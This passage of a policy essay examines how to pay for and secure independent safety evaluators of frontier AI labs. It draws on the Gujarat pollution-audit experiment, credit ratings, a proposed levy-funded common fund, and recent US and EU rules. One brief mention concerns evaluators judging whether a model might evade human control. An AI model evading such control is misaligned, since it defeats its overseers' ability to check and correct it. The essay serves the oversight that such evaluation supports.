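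In April 2025 Epoch tested the public release of o3, which scored about 10%. The gap doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, since the company had tested a different version on a different set of problems, probably with more computing power. But people who had just learned about the funding had good reason to wonder whether it had. Epoch could have avoided most of the suspicion by naming OpenAI as the funder from the start. The money did pay for a very good test, which Epoch might not have been able to build as soon without it.

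### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum published its letter on the same day that Anthropic announced the Accenture deal. More than 100 people signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for work that underlies modern AI. Some of the other signatories run evaluators that hope to work inside labs, so they would benefit from generous terms. The letter sets out five minimum conditions:

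- **Independence.** The evaluator has full editorial control and discloses its conflicts of interest. No lab owns or governs it, does other significant business with it, or makes any payment depend on its findings.
- **Several evaluators.** Each lab admits organisations with different expertise and lets them say where they disagree.
- **Transparency.** Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms, and speak freely to the lab's board. Redactions follow a time-limited process and protect only critical interests, such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
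- **Protection from retaliation.** A lab can't punish an evaluator for unflattering conclusions, and the evaluator can be confident of keeping its funding.
- **Access.** Evaluators see what the lab's own senior risk assessors see, apart from sensitive data about customers and other outsiders.

Accenture fails the condition on independence because 30,000 trained staff and a range of joint products amount to significant business. Anthropic does better on the number of evaluators. It also works with METR and with SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, and is in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face.

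METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes closest to meeting the conditions on independence and access, despite the social ties between METR's staff and lab employees. METR's funding is protected from Anthropic, but Anthropic could still restrict its access. The arrangement's transparency is harder to judge. The forum accepts redactions that protect intellectual property, and Anthropic can plausibly say that its research methods qualify, but the forum probably didn't have in mind a report that leaves out most of its best evidence.

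OpenAI has brought in several evaluators with different skills, and Transluce can communicate directly with the Safety and Security Committee, which is close to what the forum wanted. But Transluce itself says its access terms are not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. The ban on publishing results about internal models is also stricter than a redaction process, because OpenAI doesn't have to show that any particular result would harm a critical interest.

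The forum offers its AEF-1 standard as one example of how to turn such conditions into definite terms. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, an early use of the standard, opens with a statement that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. The statement covers all four companies together, so it doesn't reveal which asked for the most secrecy.

Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions it worked under at OpenAI. If other evaluators do the same, readers will be able to compare labs without seeing confidential evidence. They could check how many access requests each lab refused, or whether it had approved the evaluator's staff. A lab can still sign an agreement that falls short of the standard, and an evaluator that wants access badly enough may accept it, as Apollo did with terms it considered inadequate.

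## Required audits paid for from a common fund

A lab that dislikes an evaluator's terms can hold out for easier ones or refuse all evaluators. A law could remove both options by requiring every frontier lab to be audited, making the labs pay into a common fund, and letting the fund choose the auditors. Nobody has built such a fund for AI, but four economists have tested much of the idea on factories in India.

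### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required outside audits of its more polluting factories since 1996. Farmers had sued the state government for letting factories dump waste in an irrigation canal, and the state's high court ordered the audits. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollution and report to the state's pollution regulator.

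The system had sensible rules. Auditors had to requalify every two years, couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. But a factory could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300, less than it usually cost to take the measurements, so some auditors probably never took them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They studied 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They put about half of the plants, chosen at random, under new rules for 2009 and 2010, and the rest carried on as before. The new rules had four parts:

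- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900. This was nearly twice what the other plants reported paying, and enough to cover the work with a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
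- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

At the plants under the old rules, auditors reported that about 85% of readings met the legal limits, but the engineers found that about 56% did. Many of the auditors' false readings fell just below a limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit.

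Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. Under the new rules, these firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the limit, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

Average pollution from the factories then fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings typically vary). *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by the economists' research network, J-PAL, puts the drop at 28%. Capping the most extreme readings shrinks the effect by a third to a half, though the researchers had good reason to think those readings were genuine. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limits, so a plant slightly over had little reason to change.

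The researchers introduced the new rules as a package, so they can't say how much each part contributed. They think the parts depend on one another. Without repeat checks, an auditor could take both the fixed fee and a bribe, and without random assignment, factories could still look for a lenient auditor. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which is some separate evidence for the bonus, but the researchers didn't randomise its timing.

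Gujarat adopted random assignment and fixed fees across the state in 2015, but 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) reports that the regulator had not introduced the repeat checks four years later. Gujarat therefore runs a weaker system than the one the economists tested, and their results don't show how well it works. 3ie, which helped pay for the experiment, also found that officials in two other states had looked closely at the scheme but changed nothing.

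### What Gujarat can't show about AI

A factory's pollution has a true value, which a second team can measure with the same equipment a few days later. AI evaluators have no comparably solid reference when they judge whether a model might evade human control. Two competent teams could disagree, so a bonus for accuracy might only reward the first team for guessing what the second would say.

The factories cleaned up partly because the regulator could punish them. An equally honest report about an AI model might change nothing if no official had the power to act on it. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms to choose from, while only a few organisations can currently test a frontier model well.

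Finally, the Gujarat auditors were inventing numbers, often for very little money, and nobody has shown that AI evaluators do this. The experiment also didn't cover the more likely problem of evaluators avoiding awkward tests. It is strong evidence that auditors respond to who chooses and pays them, but a poor guide to how much a common fund would improve the work of AI evaluators.

### Credit ratings before 2008

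The American credit rating industry is a better-known example of clients choosing their own examiner. Rating agencies grade how likely borrowers are to repay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled mortgages into securities and paid an agency to grade them. Kalkar and colleagues describe how a bank that didn't get the top grade, AAA, from one agency could go to another. Risky mortgages ended up in securities with top grades, and investors who trusted those grades lost heavily when house prices fell.

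The agencies' methods also underestimated how many mortgages could fail together, so the way they were paid doesn't explain the whole disaster. But Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that suggest it mattered. Griffin and Tang (2011) found that, within one agency, the staff who monitored existing ratings judged risk more accurately than the staff who dealt with new business. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by companies probably had more business to lose.

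Government made the problem worse by giving certain credit rating agencies official status. A high rating was valuable to a bank even if nobody believed the analysis behind it. An official AI safety certificate could become valuable in the same way.

### How a common fund would work

Kalkar and colleagues have set out the most detailed plan for avoiding this in AI. It is for independent verification organisations (IVOs), which governments license or designate to check AI systems or developers against set requirements.

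The plan begins with a law requiring companies to pay a fee in advance, based on how much evaluation they were likely to need. A lab with several model families, frequent changes and complicated access arrangements would pay more than a lab with one simple product.

A fund administrator would collect the money. A separate body would decide which organisations qualified as IVOs, so no single group of officials would control both licensing and payments. Neither the companies nor the evaluators would help govern the fund. A publicly accountable body would approve its budget and fees, and outside accountants would check its books every year.

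When a system needed evaluating, qualified IVOs would submit plans describing their tests, staff, security and costs. A committee with fixed terms would reject inadequate plans before comparing prices. The company could object that an evaluator had a conflict of interest or lacked a necessary skill, but it couldn't pick a replacement.

The fund's administrator would pay the evaluator in stages, for instance when it finished collecting data, handed over its evidence and delivered the final assessment. The administrator would check that qualified people had followed the agreed plan and explained any changes to it. The evaluator would earn the same amount however many faults it found. The administrator wouldn't need to see the findings, which would make it harder to reward findings it liked.

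Part of the money would go into a protected reserve for repeating tests, investigating incidents and checking whether a company had fixed a fault. Neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block this work. Other parts would pay for better methods, new evaluators, public reporting and the fund's own costs.

The reserve is the part of the plan closest to Gujarat's repeat checks, but it would be used in response to documented risks, whereas the engineers in Gujarat chose readings at random. Kalkar and colleagues also want the licensing body to review some randomly chosen evaluations. That part of the plan is worth protecting when budgets are tight, because an evaluator that can predict which of its reports someone will check has less reason to be careful with the others.

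Choosing evaluators by competition has a similar weakness. A committee can match an evaluator's skills to the job better than a lottery can, but evaluators may learn what the committee likes to hear. The fund could reduce this risk by having the committee decide which bids are good enough and then drawing lots among them.

Funding doesn't give an evaluator access to a lab, so the plan also includes an arbitration body with the power to settle disputes over access. If important evidence was still missing, the evaluator could report that it had too little information to reach a conclusion, so a company couldn't pass by hiding evidence.

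### Precedents for the fund

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) is the main American model. Congress created it in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) notes that Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned millions of dollars in consulting fees from the company. The PCAOB inspects the work of accounting firms and can punish them. Public companies and stockbrokers must pay its fees, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial markets regulator, oversees it.

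The PCAOB shows that a government can make an industry pay for oversight without giving it control of the money. But the fees pay only for checking the auditors. Each company still hires and pays its own auditor, the arrangement that caused trouble at Enron, though auditors are now better supervised. Three former heads of the SEC had told Congress that companies should have to change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't require it.

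The Health Effects Institute, which studies how air pollution affects people, comes closer to separating sponsors from findings. The EPA and the world's motor vehicle industry fund it, but one independent committee oversees the research and another reviews the results. However, the institute studies pollution in general, and a carmaker has much less to fear from a study of exhaust fumes than a lab has from a report on its newest model, so the AI fund would face more pressure.

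Unlike either American body, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order a review of a bank or other financial firm by a "skilled person", choose the reviewer itself and make the firm pay. It uses this power to look into particular concerns, not to review every firm every year, but the power shows that a regulator can choose the reviewer without taxpayers having to pay.

Voluntary funds are less secure. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, but the board still needs Meta to add money to the trust. A common fund for AI audits would have the same problem if the labs could decide each year whether to contribute.

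### Independence rules for the auditors

Even if a common fund paid for audits, evaluators could still have other ties to a lab. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) borrows many of its proposed rules from financial auditing. It says lead auditors shouldn't own shares in the lab they examine, and other team members should disclose any they hold. Auditing firms should keep audits strictly separate from consulting. People who move between a lab and an auditor, in either direction, should have to wait before taking part in an audit of that lab.

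A strict waiting period could exclude many of the few people who understand frontier models. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting people who recently left a lab work as subcontractors on narrow technical questions while someone else leads the audit. This is a sensible compromise if the lead auditor understands the work well enough to challenge the subcontractors.

Brundage and colleagues' rule on income is harder to apply. An audit firm shouldn't depend too heavily on any one client, and in other fields the limit is typically 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. A firm would need at least seven clients to meet the 15% limit and at least ten to meet the 10% limit. There are too few frontier labs for a specialist evaluator to meet either limit from lab fees alone, though Accenture would meet both easily, despite its other business with Anthropic. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need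 a higher limit.

Many of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and other organisations that would gain work from compulsory audits, but the paper doesn't argue for a payment system that suits them. It warns against letting labs choose and pay their auditors, lists several alternatives, and says the evidence is too thin to recommend one. It calls for progress on an alternative by the end of 2026.

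### What a levy would raise

A simple way to fund audits would be to charge each lab a small share of its revenue. A 0.1% levy would raise $17 million a quarter from a lab with quarterly revenue of $17 billion, a realistic figure for one of the largest labs in late 2026.

0.1% × $17 billion = $17 million

Four such quarters would raise $68 million a year. The amount of evaluation this would buy depends on costs that evaluators rarely publish, so the figures below are assumptions. The staff numbers are close to METR's, and the cost per person is near the top of the salaries METR advertises.

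| Assumed yearly cost of one evaluator | Amount |
|---|---|
| 40 staff at $500,000 each, including benefits | $20 million |
| Computing power | $10 million |
| Secure offices and equipment, legal advice and insurance | $4 million |
| Total | $34 million |

On these assumptions, one lab's levy would pay for two evaluators. If the fund kept a quarter of the money for repeat tests, training and administration, $51 million would remain, enough for one and a half evaluators. Britain's AI Security Institute gets £66 million a year, somewhat more than the whole levy.

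Computing power is the least certain cost. If it cost $50 million instead of $10 million, the evaluator would need $74 million a year, and one lab's levy couldn't cover that. Much of that money would also go back to the labs, which sell access to their models. A law could avoid this by making each lab supply the necessary computing power free, in addition to the levy. The lab couldn't withdraw it after an unwelcome report, as it can with the free credits that evaluators accept now.

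Koivula and Tlaie proposed a different charge in 2025. Companies would voluntarily contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million each at the time. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would help start the fund, and an independent nonprofit would run it. Basing contributions on capital spending has one clear advantage over basing them on revenue, because a lab can build a dangerous model before it sells anything. But many labs rent their computers, and rent doesn't count as capital spending. A levy on everything a lab spends on computing would cover both rented and purchased computers.

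Pooling the money would also help pay for audits of smaller labs. A company with $500 million in annual revenue would pay only $500,000 under the 0.1% levy, enough for one member of staff in the example. Its model might need as much testing as a larger rival's, and the fund could use the rival's money to test it.

### What the laws require so far

On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require frontier developers to have yearly outside audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 1 January 2028 as the start date for the audit requirement.

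The law, SB 315, covers companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using very large amounts of computing power. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the text the state senate passed, lets each company choose and pay its own auditor. The payment can't depend on the result, and neither side may have a "financial interest" in the other. The act doesn't define that phrase, so it is unclear whether the rule would exclude an auditor that sold the company other services.

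Auditors get a legal right to see what they reasonably need, including full versions of documents the company has published with redactions. The company can make them read confidential material on its premises and can restrict note-taking. The auditor must name the staff involved, disclose their conflicts of interest and say whether the company has substantially complied with the law. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a copy of the report, from which it may remove trade secrets. It may also redact the copy it sends to state officials.

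The penalties are small for companies of this size. A first violation can cost up to $1 million, which is about eight minutes' revenue for a lab that takes in $17 billion a quarter, and later ones can cost up to $3 million. Only the state's attorney general can sue. An evaluator or member of the public who found a violation would have to persuade that office to act, and could not bring the kind of private lawsuit that fee-shifting supports.

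The act already requires each large developer to pay its share of what the state spends on administering the law. Illinois could add the cost of the audits to that charge and assign the auditors itself. This would require a new law, but the state already has a way to collect the money.

California took a different approach in September 2026. Under SB 813, a state agency will designate IVOs that can show expertise, independence and documented methods. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. SB 813 doesn't require any developer to hire an IVO, so it may improve the quality of the evaluators without giving them any work.

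Connecticut's HB 5222, passed in May 2026, set up a pilot in which the state can approve up to five IVOs to assess AI systems against its own risk standards. Companies take part voluntarily, but a company that passes can use the result to support its case in a civil lawsuit. This gives companies a reason to volunteer, but it also gives the certificate legal value, as official status did for credit ratings. A company that can choose its IVO will want the one most likely to approve its system. The state could easily prevent this by assigning IVOs at random, since it would have at most five to manage.

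Two other states have done less. Virginia has ordered a study of whether IVOs would be useful, and an Ohio bill would create a voluntary licence.

The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require the largest developers to be assessed every six months. The Commerce Department would license the evaluators, and CAISI would develop standards for their work. Licensing can exclude incompetent evaluators, but a lab could still choose a lenient one unless the law gave that choice to someone else.

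Signing the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that follow it can more easily show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Brundage and colleagues say that signatories must have independent external evaluations if they can find qualified evaluators. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed by January 2026. The exception for a shortage of evaluators is understandable, but it gives labs a reason not to help new evaluators develop, because a shortage might let them avoid evaluation.

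| Law, bill or code | Is evaluation required? | Who chooses the evaluator? | Who pays? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | The developer | The developer |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | The developer, if it wants an evaluation | Presumably the developer |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | No | The state approves up to five; companies volunteer | Presumably the company |
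| FRONTIER AI Act (bill) | Yes, every six months | The Commerce Department licenses evaluators | No common fund mentioned |
| EU code of practice | Yes for signatories, if they can find an evaluator | The signatory | Presumably the signatory |

Kalkar and colleagues mention no common fund in any of the American measures, though they had every reason to point one out if they had found it. Legislators have begun to decide who is qualified to evaluate AI and, in Illinois, to require evaluations, but the labs still choose and pay the evaluators.

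### Control of the fund

Labs that couldn't choose their evaluators would have a strong reason to influence whoever chose them. They could lobby for sympathetic people on the committee, or for technical rules that only friendly evaluators could meet. Evaluators might also try to capture the fund by persuading the people who run it that only organisations like theirs were qualified.

Fixed terms, published decisions, a ban on members with recent ties to either group, and assigning work by lottery would all help. The labs would also find it harder to influence a committee that served all of them, because they compete and one lab's favourite evaluator might alarm the rest. But they share an interest in lenient evaluations, so competition wouldn't fully protect the fund.

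Even an honestly run fund could have too much power over an evaluator if it supplied nearly all of the evaluator's income. Halpern warned of this risk in the proposed national fund for public interest law. So donors should keep supporting evaluators after a levy begins, especially by paying for tests that the fund has turned down.

### The shortage of evaluators

Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full time at specialist organisations and government institutes evaluating the safety of frontier AI. Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between a leading lab's model releases at about two months. If a law suddenly demanded a thorough audit of every release, evaluators would either miss deadlines or hire people who weren't ready. Brundage and colleagues worry that badly designed requirements could encourage auditors to churn out poor work.

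A shortage of evaluators also weakens the fund's main advantage. If only two organisations can test a model for biological dangers, choosing between them at random makes little difference, and each knows that the fund can't easily replace it.

These are good reasons to introduce the duty gradually, but weak reasons to delay the levy. Evaluators are unlikely to train many people for work that may never arrive, but a secure fund could pay for training before the first compulsory audits. Kalkar and colleagues would license organisations for particular kinds of work and let several combine on one evaluation. A small group of computer security experts could then take part without hiring biologists and lawyers.

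The fund would still need to find out whether new evaluators were any good. Kalkar and colleagues suggest testing them the way forensic laboratories test their staff, with samples whose answers the testers already know. An AI version could give evaluators a model with a planted fault and see whether they found it. Where possible, they wouldn't know which job was the test. Gujarat's pollution readings could be checked against a true value, and planted faults would partly make up for the lack of one in AI evaluation.

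### Federal preemption

Congress can preempt, or override, state laws. A June 2026 discussion draft of a federal bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, proposed twice-yearly audits by CAISI-licensed evaluators and would override some state AI laws. A state that spent years building a fund could lose it if Congress passed a weaker law.

Developers reasonably complain about having to satisfy many states at once. Levi and colleagues describe the state laws as an emerging patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the laws of California, New York and Illinois are similar enough to form a national standard in practice. Both are partly right because the three states have similar reporting rules, but only Illinois requires yearly audits.

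Illinois has already planned for a federal law. Its act lets a developer comply by following federal rules that are at least substantially equivalent, including on independent audits. Congress could take the same approach by overriding a state's audit requirement only when an equally strong federal one is in force. A single national fund would then be simpler than several state funds, and labs wouldn't pay for the same tests twice.

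If Congress does nothing, a few large states could still achieve a lot. Lawmakers estimate that Illinois, California and New York make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026), and few labs would give up that much of the market to avoid a 0.1% levy.

The federal draft would also protect licensed evaluators from lawsuits unless their misconduct was deliberate. Evaluators need protection from labs that might sue over an unfavorable report, but the immunity, as Kalkar and colleagues describe it, would also cover an evaluator that carelessly approved a dangerous model. Congress could limit the protection to lawsuits brought by the companies they evaluate.

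### Catastrophes and everyday harm

Most of these laws and bills focus on disasters. The Illinois act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Kalkar and colleagues object that this leaves out harm AI is already doing, such as unfair decisions about job applicants. They want evaluators to study AI where people use it, and they want the businesses that use it to contribute to the fund as well. The gap they describe is real, though some of them work for organisations that do this kind of evaluation and would benefit from a broader law.

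There is a good argument for starting required audits with the labs and the worst dangers. Outsiders can often detect discrimination by testing a finished product, as Buolamwini and Gebru did with face analysis, but they can't examine an unreleased model without the lab's help. Compulsory access is most valuable where there is no other way to check. It would also be impossible to staff audits of every business that uses AI. In one survey that Kalkar and colleagues cite, 91% of North American respondents said their organisations used AI for at least one purpose.

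The fund could, however, cover more than the first audits do. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors of frontier labs also examine false medical information, stolen user data and chatbots that encourage self-harm. These problems involve the same companies and many of the same records, so adding them to the audits would cost much less than auditing thousands of employers. The fund could also reserve a fixed share of the levy for tests of AI in schools, hospitals and hiring, and let people outside the labs propose what to test.
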